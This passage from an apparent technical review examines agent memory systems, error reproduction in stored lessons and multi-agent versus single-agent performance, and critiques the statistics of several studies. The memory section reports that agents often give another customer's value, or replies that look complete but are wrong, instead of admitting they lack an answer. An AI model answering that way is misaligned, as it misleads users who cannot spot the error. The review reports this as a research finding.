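|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0%, 0% | 37, 37 | 57%, 54% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 10%, 8% | 29, 18 | 87%, 35% |
| SimpleMem (extracted facts) | 8%, 0% | 29, 11 | 43%, 9% |
| Notes the agent manages itself | 76%, 9% | 17, 3 | 50%, 6% |
| Running summary | 88%, 56% | 15, 21 | 56%, 13% |

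A better model improves only the steps that the model itself performs. Self-managed notes improved greatly because a better model writes better notes. It can't improve a search over raw text. The text keeps all the information, but the search increasingly returns the wrong passages. When that happens, the agent usually gives another person's value rather than reporting that it has no answer, so a user wouldn't notice the error.

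The running summary did very well in the tests by Mishra and Mishra but badly here, probably because the history here was longer. A summary can still hold every fact after five short conversations, but after 50 sessions it has to drop some, and each rewrite can lose more. A developer who chose a running summary because it did well in a short test could therefore find that it works badly over many sessions.

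No system is best on all four measures, as Zhu and colleagues stress, but the best systems differ only slightly. With Claude Haiku 5.5, SimpleMem and self-managed notes each lost at most 6% on any measure over 50 sessions, so a good memory system with a recent model hardly declined on these questions.

Switching models can make an agent lose more of its stored facts. When another model took over a memory that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been rewriting and consolidating, the share of facts lost by the end was 64 percentage points higher than without the switch. Search-based systems were almost unaffected. Newer models don't necessarily keep more facts. In a normal run with memory that the model rewrites and consolidates, Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of the facts and Haiku 5.5 lost 88%.

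To trace an error to a stage, Zhu and colleagues repeat the questions under two artificial conditions. In one, a perfect search returns the right items from the agent's own store, along with any competing ones. In the other, the agent receives the relevant passages of the original conversations, so neither writing nor retrieval can have gone wrong. If A is accuracy, then

retrieval error = A(perfect search) − A(normal)

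writing error = A(original passages) − A(perfect search)

use error = 1 − A(original passages)

Suppose an agent answers 50% of questions correctly in normal operation, 80% with a perfect search and 95% when given the original passages. Retrieval then accounts for 30 points of the loss, writing the notes for 15 and using the retrieved material for 5, so the developer should start by improving the search. The split is only a guide because the stages affect one another. For instance, better notes are also easier to search.

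The benchmark probably understates the losses in real use, because its questions specify which fact to recall. When Zhu and colleagues instead requested a task that depended on the fact, such as writing an email to "my gym", accuracy fell across the systems they tested. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and the agent asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of them. Agents struggled with questions about how often a value had changed, even when they had the full history in the prompt.

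### Lessons that reproduce their own mistakes

Agents can also store general lessons about how to do a task, like the self-critiques in Reflexion. Suppose the refund agent once sent a parcel to the address on a customer's last order, which happened to be right, and saved the rule "use the address on the last order". That rule can do harm in two ways. First, the agent may retrieve it in July and send Mei Davis's bottle to her old home, which is simple reuse of an error. Second, the record of that July task also goes into memory. When the agent next looks through its records for lessons, it may see the same behaviour and write the rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this second harm error reproduction.

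The researchers tested three models on text-based benchmarks of household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. Each agent attempted 50 training tasks in each of ten rounds and updated its memory as it went. They then froze the memory and tested the agent on new tasks. The table shows average success over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
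|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records of past attempts, and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Agents did better on average with every kind of memory than with none, despite the paper's title. But adding stored lessons to records lowered success in seven of the nine combinations.

The last row is the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Anti-Persistence. The agent keeps records of its attempts and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task it does one of four things: it reads similar records as they are, extracts useful actions from successful attempts, draws up a plan from them, or writes warnings based on failures. It follows this guidance once and then throws it away. To choose among the four modes, the program looks up ten similar past tasks and scores each mode:

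score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln 10 / n)

The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if writing the guidance took an extra model call. Similar and recent tasks count for more. The variable n is the number of times the mode appears among the ten tasks, so the second term favours modes the agent has seldom tried.

Anti-Persistence did better than records alone by 6.4 points, but it also adds the guidance and the choice of mode. A separate comparison isolates the effect of keeping lessons. Both versions wrote guidance for the current task, and one discarded it while the other stored it for later retrieval. Discarding it was better in all four settings:

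| Model and benchmark | Discarded | Stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

The harm was much greater for Llama-4-Scout than for Qwen3-Coder-Next. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout with stored lessons scored slightly below the 29.3% it achieved without memory, while Qwen3-Coder-Next with stored lessons still scored far above its no-memory result of 70.4%.

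This comparison shows that stored lessons did harm, but not whether reuse or reproduction caused the harm. To test reuse alone, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-Next ready-made lessons for 30 tasks in a simulated set of apps and did not let it write its own. The model succeeded on 23% of tasks without lessons, 40% with correct lessons (five more tasks) and 20% with wrong ones (one fewer). This is weak evidence that wrong lessons hurt and somewhat better evidence that correct ones help.

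To test whether harmful lessons lead to new harmful ones, the study traced each new lesson to its "ancestors", the stored lessons that were in the prompt when the agent produced the records behind it. The study flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least 5 points lower on tasks where it had retrieved that lesson than on the others. In most of the six settings, new lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks.

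But hard tasks could produce the same pattern. A lesson about a difficult kind of task will look harmful because the agent often fails at such tasks, and so will any later lesson about them. The researchers don't report how many lessons were in each group, and they say the audit can't establish cause. A test of cause would delete a faulty lesson from two copies of the memory, keep the records made under its influence in one copy, replace them in the other, and see in which copy the fault comes back. Until someone does this, error reproduction is a plausible mechanism but not a demonstrated one.

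Checking lessons before storing them had mixed results. On the shopping tasks, when GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson, the success rate of the agent that kept only lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Anti-Persistence and keeping records alone used about the same number of model calls, averaging 9.3 and 9.5 per task.

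Anti-Persistence can't rule out reproduction either, because the temporary guidance still influences the records the agent keeps. The study's tasks also had no facts that changed over time. Mei Davis's records would contain both the March and the June address, and retrieval did worst in that situation. An agent that serves returning customers may therefore need to overwrite an address when it changes, but work out its lessons afresh from the records each time.

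## What does the largest controlled study show about tools and teams together?

Long tool lists and long histories both make a single agent less reliable, so a developer might divide the work among a team of agents. Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, ran the largest controlled test of this approach. They concluded that teams are at a disadvantage on tasks that involve many tools, because coordination then takes more work, and that a team adds little once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Their data give some support to the second conclusion but almost none to the first.

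### Six benchmarks, five structures

The study compares a single agent with independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams on six benchmarks. Finance-Agent has questions like those an entry-level analyst has to answer, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require information from several web pages. In PlanCraft, the agent makes a Minecraft item from the materials it has. WorkBench covers office tasks such as email and scheduling, SWE-bench Verified consists of real software issues, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench provides 2 tools, and WorkBench provides 16.

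Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted the first four benchmarks in all five structures, which makes 180 configurations. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench add 80, for a total of 260. Adding 80 implies eight models on each of those two benchmarks, but the results list nine. Teams in the main comparison had three working agents built from the same model, and centralized and hybrid teams also had an orchestrator.

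Each configuration attempted each task once, so the study measures average success but can't show how often a team would succeed at the same task eight times in a row. It used 100 tasks each for BrowseComp-Plus, PlanCraft and WorkBench, 50 for finance, and only 20 each for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

All structures had the same prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues also say that they matched budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but other figures in the paper don't fit this. The settings allow a single agent 10 steps, while a centralized team can run five rounds in which three agents take three steps each, for a total of 45 steps plus the orchestrator's. Single agents and centralized teams had almost the same average success, but single agents achieved 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the centralized teams must have used about three times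 as many tokens. If teams did have more computation, that could explain some of their gains in this study, and it makes their losses more convincing.

The findings also changed between editions. The first edition covered the 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and an edition of April 2026 added the other two. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) then published the study in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The new title matches a change of emphasis in the April edition, which calls the 45% rule the most robust result and describes the effects of tools and error amplification only as "directional patterns". With the two added benchmarks, the formula that predicts success from the features of a task and a team explained 37.3% of the variation in held-out results, down from 52.4%.

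### Large gains in finance, large losses in planning

The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much each kind of team changed it. The changes are relative, so +81% in finance means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +74% |
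| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% |

The largest gain was 80.8%, for centralized teams in finance, and the largest loss was 70.0%, for independent teams on PlanCraft, where success fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. Hybrid teams gained 73.1% in finance and lost 39.1% on PlanCraft. Because the tasks differ so much, the average change is not very informative. The first edition reports an average of −3.5%, with a 95% interval from −18.6% to +25.7%. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because the interval is centred on +3.5% and the results by benchmark also average slightly above zero.

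To explain the contrast, Kim and colleagues compared transcripts from both benchmarks. On a finance question about a merger, the single agent searched the news, then the US regulator's database of company filings, and spent turns 3 to 7 following leads one at a time without researching the question broadly enough. In the centralized team, one agent researched regulation and news, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations. None of them had to wait for another's result, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

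In one PlanCraft task, the single agent made a diorite wall in three turns. It looked up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in two rows of three), moved the blocks onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The look-up was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was needed. Each crafting step also changes the materials available for the next, so agents can do little in parallel.

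These transcripts make the gain in finance easy to understand, but they only partly explain the loss on PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues blame messages that used up the budget, yet the independent teams, which exchanged no messages, had the largest loss. The limit on steps may be a better explanation, because each team member had fewer steps than the single agent. If three agents share ten steps, each has about three, which is just enough for the wall but too few for a longer recipe. Some of the loss may therefore come from how the study divided the budget rather than from teamwork itself.

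The study doesn't give developers a reliable way to tell in advance which kind of task they have. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, and suggest that using a team lowers performance above about 0.40. But Finance-Agent, where teams gained the most, scores 0.407, and PlanCraft, where they lost the most, scores 0.419, so the score can't separate the two. The score is also partly circular, because it is calculated partly from how much performance teams lost on the benchmark. Kim and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on whether a task divides into independent parts. That fits both transcripts, but they inferred it from the results and did not separately measure how well each task divides.

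### The 45% rule

The rule comes from the prediction formula. Two of its terms describe what happens as the number of agents, n, grows. In the first edition, they amount to:

effect of more agents = (0.052 − 0.404 × s) × log(1 + n)

Here s is the single agent's success on the task, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The bracket is positive when s is below 0.052/0.404, or 0.129, so more agents help on harder tasks and hurt on easier ones. Kim and colleagues convert 0.129 to a success rate of about 45%. It should be slightly above the single-agent average of 46.6%, because 0.129 is above average, but the difference is small.

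The turning point can't be located precisely, because no benchmark in either edition has an average single-agent success rate between 35% and 52%. A limit of 40% or 50% would divide the six benchmarks in the same way.

The statistical support is also weaker than the April edition suggests. Results from the same benchmark share its peculiarities, so the 260 configurations are not 260 independent pieces of evidence. A cluster-robust test accounts for this by treating each benchmark as a group. The rule depends on a term in the formula that combines single-agent success with the number of agents. At the usual 5% level, that term passes neither this test nor a correction for testing 19 hypotheses at once (p = 0.105 and 0.084). Kim and colleagues report that the rule passes both, but the p-values they give (0.004 and 0.018) belong to the term for single-agent success alone. That term was positive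 in the first edition, which means only that teams do well on tasks where single agents also do well.

The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench list every model separately, so the table compares, for each model, the single agent with the average of the four teams.

| Single agent's success | Cases | Teams better on average |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 9 | 6 |
| Exactly 45% | 1 | 0 |
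| Above 45% | 8 | 0 |

When a single agent scored above 45%, teams never did better on average. Below that score, teams did better in all three cases on SWE-bench Verified but in only three of six on Terminal-Bench, so a low single-agent score doesn't ensure that a team will help. The largest gain was for GPT-5 nano, which solved 5% of the SWE-bench issues alone and about 31% in teams.

Chance would produce some of this pattern even if teams had no effect. With 20 tasks, the 95% interval around a score of 50% extends 20 points either way. A single agent that scores 70% partly through luck will tend to look better than its teams, and an unlucky one will tend to look worse. Comparing teams with a second run of the single agent would remove this effect, but each configuration ran only once.

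Three newer models, which Kim and colleagues had not used to fit the formula, also follow the rule on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 45% of the questions alone, and its four teams averaged 42.5%. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 36% alone and averaged 44.5% in teams, while Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 34% alone and averaged 41% in teams. The paper reports larger gains, of 3 to 14 points, because it compares the single agent with the best of the four teams. The best of four noisy scores will usually beat a single score, even if all five systems are equally good.

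The formula failed to choose the best structure for any of the same three newer models. It chose the hybrid team every time and predicted 56% success, but the hybrid teams scored 39%, 44% and 40%, and a centralized or decentralized team did best in each case. In a post for Google Research, Kim and colleagues wrote that the formula finds the best structure for 87% of "unseen tasks". The April edition describes the 87% more narrowly, as the result for held-out configurations within the benchmarks used to fit the formula.

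If the rule holds, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve. Later studies test it on other tasks and control the budget more strictly. For now, the rule is a reasonable warning against adding agents to a system that already works fairly well, but it isn't a sound basis for a design threshold.

### Three ways to count errors

The study's most quoted figure is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. Kim and colleagues define amplification as the team's chance of failure divided by the single agent's. On the first four benchmarks, independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of attempts and single agents on 46.6%, so the ratio is

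(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18

By this definition, the ratio cannot be 17.2. If a single agent fails 53.4% of the time, even a team that fails every time has a ratio of only 1/0.534, or 1.87. The figure of 17.2 is a different measure, which the April edition calls "trace-level". It is estimated from errors in the record of the agents' work, whether or not those errors led to a failed task.

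| Measure | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate relative to a single agent | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Trace-based amplification | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The paper also reports a third measure, the rate of factual errors. Independent teams made 4.6% more of these errors than single agents, while teams whose members check one another's work, a group that includes centralized teams, made 22.7% fewer. By the other two measures, however, centralized teams amplify errors more than fourfold and fail about as often as single agents.

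The trace-based amplification figure doesn't help much to predict success either. In the first edition, it had no significant effect alone (p = 0.441) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.506). In the April edition, its combination with single-agent success was significant under clustering (p = 0.030), but not after correction for the number of tests.

Multiplying an agent's failure rate by 17 therefore doesn't give a valid estimate of how often a team will fail. The 1.18 figure is only an average. Independent teams failed about 0.69 times as often as single agents in finance and 1.92 times as often on PlanCraft.

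The breakdown by type of error is more useful because it shows which types checking can catch. The figures are error rates, and the range for single agents covers differences within the study.

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated calculation error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
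| Leaves out something established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Agents misunderstand or obstruct each other | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

An orchestrator that reads several reports can notice when they disagree or when one lacks a fact that another contains. An independent team has no such step, so its error rates stay within the single agent's range. Rounding errors are harder to catch by reading. Hybrid teams had a calculation error rate of 26.4%, higher than that of single agents, and by far the highest rate of coordination failures, at 12.4%.

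### What coordination costs

These checks take many extra turns. The next table gives averages for the first four benchmarks. "Overhead" is the number of extra turns relative to a single agent, and "efficiency" is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns. A centralized team's efficiency is 0.463 / (27.7/7.2), or 0.120.

| Structure | Success | Turns | Overhead | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
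| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | – | 0.466 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 0.234 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 0.132 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 0.120 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 0.074 |

Hybrid teams used 60% more turns than centralized teams but did not succeed significantly more often. Their success rates differed by 1.1 points (p = 0.542).

Kim and colleagues predict that turns grow faster than the number of agents, following the formula 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724. This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six. They fitted the formula to the averages of the five structures, which had between one and four agents, so it is weak evidence about larger teams. The paper separately estimates 12.8 to 20.1 turns for six agents, well below the formula's 69.

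From this curve, they conclude that teams hit a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents, but their test of team size doesn't support a limit that low. They ran teams of three, five, seven and nine agents with two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model, the decentralized team peaked with fewer agents, and the centralized team gained little beyond five. The best size depends on the model and the structure, but two models are too few to show how.

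The study also tested teams that mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. In the first edition, Claude teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 42%, against 32% for teams of strong models only, which suggested that a cheaper model could serve as the orchestrator. The April edition still gives the mixed team 42% but puts the all-strong team at 43%, so the mixed team no longer has an advantage. All seven mixed centralized teams did worse than a team using only the stronger model. Among the mixed teams, strong workers with a weak orchestrator beat the reverse by 2 to 5 points for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. With 100 tasks, each of those differences could be noise, but the agreement across the three families is weak evidence that the pattern is real.

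### Do tools penalise teams?

One term in the prediction formula multiplies a system's efficiency score by the number of tools. Its coefficient was −0.267 in the first edition and −0.096 in the April edition. Kim and colleagues interpret the term as a "tool-coordination trade-off", in which teams lose more as tasks involve more tools.

The sign points the other way. A negative coefficient lowers the predicted success most when efficiency and the number of tools are both high, and the single agent has the highest efficiency. The first edition works through an example with 16 tools:

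single agent: −0.267 × 0.466 × 16 = −1.99

hybrid team: −0.267 × 0.074 × 16 = −0.32

It then concludes that single agents incur a "minimal" penalty, although their penalty is about six times as large as the team's. Neither number is a real change in success, since a success rate can't fall by 1.99 and the coefficients apply to standardized values, not raw ones. With the April edition's coefficient, the penalties are −0.72 for the single agent and −0.11 for the team. Whether the values are raw or standardized, the term by itself predicts that additional tools hurt the single agent more than the team.

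Another term in the first edition's formula does fit the authors' interpretation. It combines overhead with the number of tools, and its coefficient of −0.162 lowers the predicted success of teams that take many extra turns on tool-heavy tasks. But efficiency is success divided by one plus overhead, so this term and the efficiency term depend on the same turn counts. When two predictors are this closely related, a formula can assign them effects that largely cancel, and then neither coefficient is safe to interpret on its own. Efficiency also includes the success rate, which the formula is meant to predict.

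A deeper problem is that each benchmark has one fixed set of tools. WorkBench has 16 tools and Terminal-Bench has 2, but they also differ in their tasks, their scoring and how easily the work divides. No formula can separate the effect of the tools from the effects of these other differences. The number of tools takes at most six values, so the 260 configurations provide at most six data points about it. Treating the configurations as independent makes the coefficient of −0.096 look significant (p = 0.002), but the cluster-robust test raises the p-value to 0.205. Even that test may be too lenient, because such tests tend to understate uncertainty when there are so few groups.

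In the formula, more tools also go with higher success overall (p < 0.001, or 0.172 under clustering). A simpler explanation than a benefit from the tools themselves is that WorkBench has the most tools and is also the benchmark on which single agents did best. It would be surprising if having a longer tool list to read helped an agent.

The raw results don't show a penalty for teams that grows with the number of tools. On WorkBench, which has 16 tools, decentralized teams did 5.6% better than single agents and centralized teams did 1.2% worse. On Terminal-Bench, which has 2 tools and where the claimed penalty should be smallest, centralized teams did 19.2% worse. The study's largest loss was on PlanCraft, which has 4 tools, and its largest gain was on Finance-Agent, which has 5.

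These comparisons don't show that tools favour teams either, because both differences are smaller than their margins of error. The 19.2% loss is a fall of 6.7 points over 20 tasks and nine models, with a 95% margin of error of about ±9 points even if every attempt is treated as independent. The gain on WorkBench is 3.5 points, with a margin of about ±4.4.

The first edition's results conflict with two of its details that seem to support the penalty. It reports that hybrid teams' success on WorkBench collapsed to 21%, but its main results put them only 1.2% below the single agent's 62.9%. It also calculates that with 16 tools, a team's overhead should not exceed about 150%, but the only team within that limit, the independent one, did worst on WorkBench, while the decentralized team did best with an overhead of 263%.

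A fair test would give single agents and teams the same tasks with 4 tools and then with 16, adding only tools that the tasks don't need. This would measure how tools and team structure interact. Until someone runs this test, the claim that tools put teams at a disadvantage is a hypothesis.

### Split tokens and split knowledge

Kim and colleagues give one reason the hypothesis could still be true, which is that a team has to divide its tokens among its agents. If every system really had 4,800 tokens per attempt, a single agent with 7.2 turns could use about 670 per turn, a centralized team about 170 and a hybrid team about 110. A turn in which an agent compares 16 tools, picks one and fills in its arguments may need more than that. Adding tools would therefore make each turn more demanding, and a larger team would have fewer tokens to use on it.

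If this is right, the penalty should disappear when the budget is large enough. The study can't confirm this prediction because it did not vary the budget and may not have given single agents and teams equal budgets. The WorkBench results don't support it either. With equal budgets, decentralized teams would have had only about 180 tokens per turn on WorkBench, yet they did slightly better than single agents.

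Another argument is that dividing tools among agents limits what each agent can know, which a larger budget would not by itself fix. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) analyses teams with a logic in which an agent knows a fact if it is true in every situation that fits what the agent has observed. An agent's knowledge therefore depends on which results reach it. A single agent with all the tools has every result in its history, but when a developer divides the tools among several agents, each sees only part of the evidence, and there may be no agent that can draw a conclusion that needs two results.

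In the refund team, for example, the database agent finds that Mei Davis's order has arrived, and the policy adviser finds that customers may return only orders that have arrived. The team needs both facts to decide whether she can return it, so both agents have to report what they found to the orchestrator. If the database agent reports only that it found the order, the team can't decide, even though its agents have found all the evidence it needs.

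The number of such connections grows quickly as tools are added. With four tools and four agents, each agent holds one tool, so all six pairs of tools are divided between agents. With 16 tools and four agents, each agent holds four, and 96 of the 120 pairs are divided. The share of divided pairs falls from 100% to 80%, but far more pairs may require a message between agents. The effect depends on the task, and it is small if most jobs combine only tools that belong to the same agent.

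This argument is about dividing tools, which Kim and colleagues did not test, since they gave every structure the same tools. Their teams could still split knowledge to a lesser extent, because an agent doesn't automatically see the results of another agent's calls. Banu derives four theorems, on error amplification, sequential tasks, parallel tasks and the number of tools, and finds their predictions broadly consistent with published results for teams. Kim and colleagues had already reported these four effects, so agreement with their results would not be independent evidence. Their data also don't establish the effect of the number of tools.

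## When does a team beat a single agent given the same budget?

Extra computation may explain some of the gains that Kim and colleagues found, since their centralized teams probably used about three times as many tokens as a single agent. Later studies that compared teams and single agents under stricter budgets have produced different results, partly because some measure the budget in tokens and others in dollars, rounds or minutes.

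### The case for one agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team's members write on the basis of C. The messages can't hold more information about the answer than the material they come from:

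I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A single agent could write itself any messages that a team would exchange and then follow the same steps, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's.

This argument assumes that the single agent makes the best possible use of C, but real models overlook facts in long prompts. If the agent is in effect working from a damaged copy of C, the inequality no longer guarantees that it does better than the team. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that teams will catch up when the context is long or noisy. The argument also assumes that one agent can have all of C, which is false if C doesn't fit in its context window or some of it is private.

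The experiment tested four models on questions that require several facts. The single agent and each team had the same fixed budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while each team had to divide it. The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions.

| System | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
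|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Steps in sequence | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Different roles in parallel | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Subtasks in parallel | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Independent answers and a judge | 28.0% | 31.0% |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little, because that allowance is too small for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, Tran and Kiela found that the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. But they count two systems as tied if their 95% confidence intervals overlap, which can hide a real difference. With 500 tokens, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% alone and 66% in a debate on one set of questions. The debate may have scored higher because it involved more reasoning. In a single call, Gemini's visible reasoning levelled off well below the allowance, while a team made several calls and produced more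 under the same nominal budget.

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that design their own teams against a much simpler method, in which one model answers five times and the most common answer wins. They compared costs afterwards rather than fixing a budget. The simple vote generally did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The self-designed teams were clearly ahead only on very hard maths questions, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because five separate attempts and a vote are close to an independent team, these results are evidence against elaborate teams, but not against using several attempts.

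Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a task that suits a team. Each problem gives 30 days of share prices and several investors' trades, and the system has to work out which investor could have reached a profit or loss target earliest or latest. Each investor's calculation is independent of the others, so the researchers designed a team by hand whose agents look up prices and do the sums for the investors in parallel. This team was more accurate and more cost-efficient than the automatic teams, and balanced accuracy and cost better than the vote, except with GPT-4o. Part of its advantage came from ordinary code that assigned the work and compared the final dates, which the voting method didn't have.

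### One ledger for the whole conversation

A customer-service conversation is harder to divide among agents, because the agent learns what to do next from each reply. In October 2026, Yang and Shi compared their team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser with a single agent on τ²-bench. The benchmark has tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In the phone company's tasks, the customer also has tools and must use them to help fix a device. Another model, GPT-5.2, played the customer.

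Yang and Shi tested six models, and in each comparison they used the same model for the single agent and every member of the team. They ran 16 of the 18 combinations of model and domain, with 50 tasks and three attempts at each task. They collected about 7,950 conversations, including those from follow-up tests. They registered their plan in advance and published a log of every change to it.

All members of the team shared one token budget per conversation. The budget counted everything the models wrote (completion tokens), including hidden reasoning, tool calls and messages to one another, but not the text they read. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so counting input would mostly have penalized the team for sending the same prompt to several agents. Excluding input favours the team, which cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much in dollars as the single agent.

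Yang and Shi first ran the single agent without a limit. If Q is the number of tokens that was enough for three quarters of its conversations, then

team's ceiling = 4 × Q

For GPT-5 mini in the shop, Q was 18,294 tokens, so the team could use up to 73,176. The limit was four times Q because no single-agent conversation had needed more than that. It was at least five times the single agent's median use. When the remaining tokens ran low, the team received a notice to finish. When too few remained for a typical call, the conversation ended and the benchmark scored it as it stood.

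The table gives the single agent's success rate and then the team's for the 13 combinations that passed checks for technical faults. The single agent also did better in the other three, all with Qwen3.5-9B.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 42.7% → 45.3% | 68.0% → 44.7% | 32.7% → 19.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.7% → 58.0% | 76.0% → 48.0% | 77.3% → 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7% → 62.7% | 77.3% → 41.3% | 34.0% → 12.0% |
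| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% → 55.3% | 80.0% → 25.3% | 91.3% → 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | – | – | 94.7% → 23.3% |

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations and tied in the other. The main analysis leaves out Qwen3.5-4B, and across its 12 combinations the average effect was −28 points (95% interval −44 to −12).

According to Kim and colleagues' 45% rule, a team should help where the single agent scores below 45%. Only two combinations were clearly below 45%, both at the phone company, and the team scored 13 points lower than the single agent in one and 22 points lower in the other. The rule was right about all ten combinations clearly above 45%, but a simpler rule that a single agent always wins would also have been right about them.

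The study can't show whether the loss grows as models improve. Luck in the single agent's score distorts any plot of the team's gain against that score, as it may have done in Kim and colleagues' results. Yang and Shi show that the slope of such a plot tends towards

λβ − (1 − λ)

where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real skill. If λ is 0.9, the plot slopes down by 0.1 points per point even when skill makes no difference. To avoid this, they measured each model's skill by its scores in the other two domains. The resulting slope was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to 0.68, which is compatible with a steep decline or with none.

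### Why the customer-service team lost

The team ran out of tokens in 666 of its 1,950 conversations in the table, and those conversations account for 74% of the average loss. GPT-5 nano, however, lost mostly in conversations that it finished.

Yang and Shi then removed the token limit for the three combinations of model and task in which the single agent was weakest. On the phone-company tasks, the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times its median number of tokens. The GPT-5 nano team still scored 10 points below the single agent on those tasks and still tied with it on the airline tasks. With one model, more tokens could therefore make up for what the team lost to coordination, but the team didn't clearly beat the single agent in any of the three combinations.

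The adviser was meant partly to prevent database changes that the policy forbids. Unwanted changes occurred in 55 failed conversations with the single agent and 43 with the team, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Failed conversations in which a required change was never made rose from 126 with the single agent to 268 with the team. For example, the team might check whether Mei Davis is eligible for a refund but never file the return.

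The main weakness of the study is that the orchestrator ordered database changes without ever seeing the tool schemas. The researchers' plan required the database agent to execute at least 90% of these orders exactly as written. It did so for only 25% of 2,744 orders:

- 13% named a tool that doesn't exist, and the database agent used the right one instead.
- 19% had the wrong argument names, which it corrected.
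- 41% it refused or diverted, and reported back.
- 1.5% it executed with a changed value.

Most of the mismatches therefore did not put wrong data into the database. But a refused order means another round of planning, which uses some of the budget. After seeing the results, Yang and Shi built a version in which the orchestrator could read the schemas. In a trial on 15 tasks, the share of orders executed as written rose to 72% (13 of 18). They did not repeat the main test with this version, so its effect on success is unknown.

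In another control, which helps narrow down the cause, a single agent followed the team's cycle of planning and reviewing with the same budget limit, but kept everything in one context.

| Combination | Ordinary single agent | Single agent that plans and reviews | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| Phone company, GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% |
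| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

In both phone-company combinations, the team did clearly worse than the agent that planned and reviewed alone, so extra planning doesn't explain the whole loss. But the single agent could see the tool schemas and the team's planner couldn't, so we can't tell how much of the gap between them came from dividing the work and how much from hiding the schemas.

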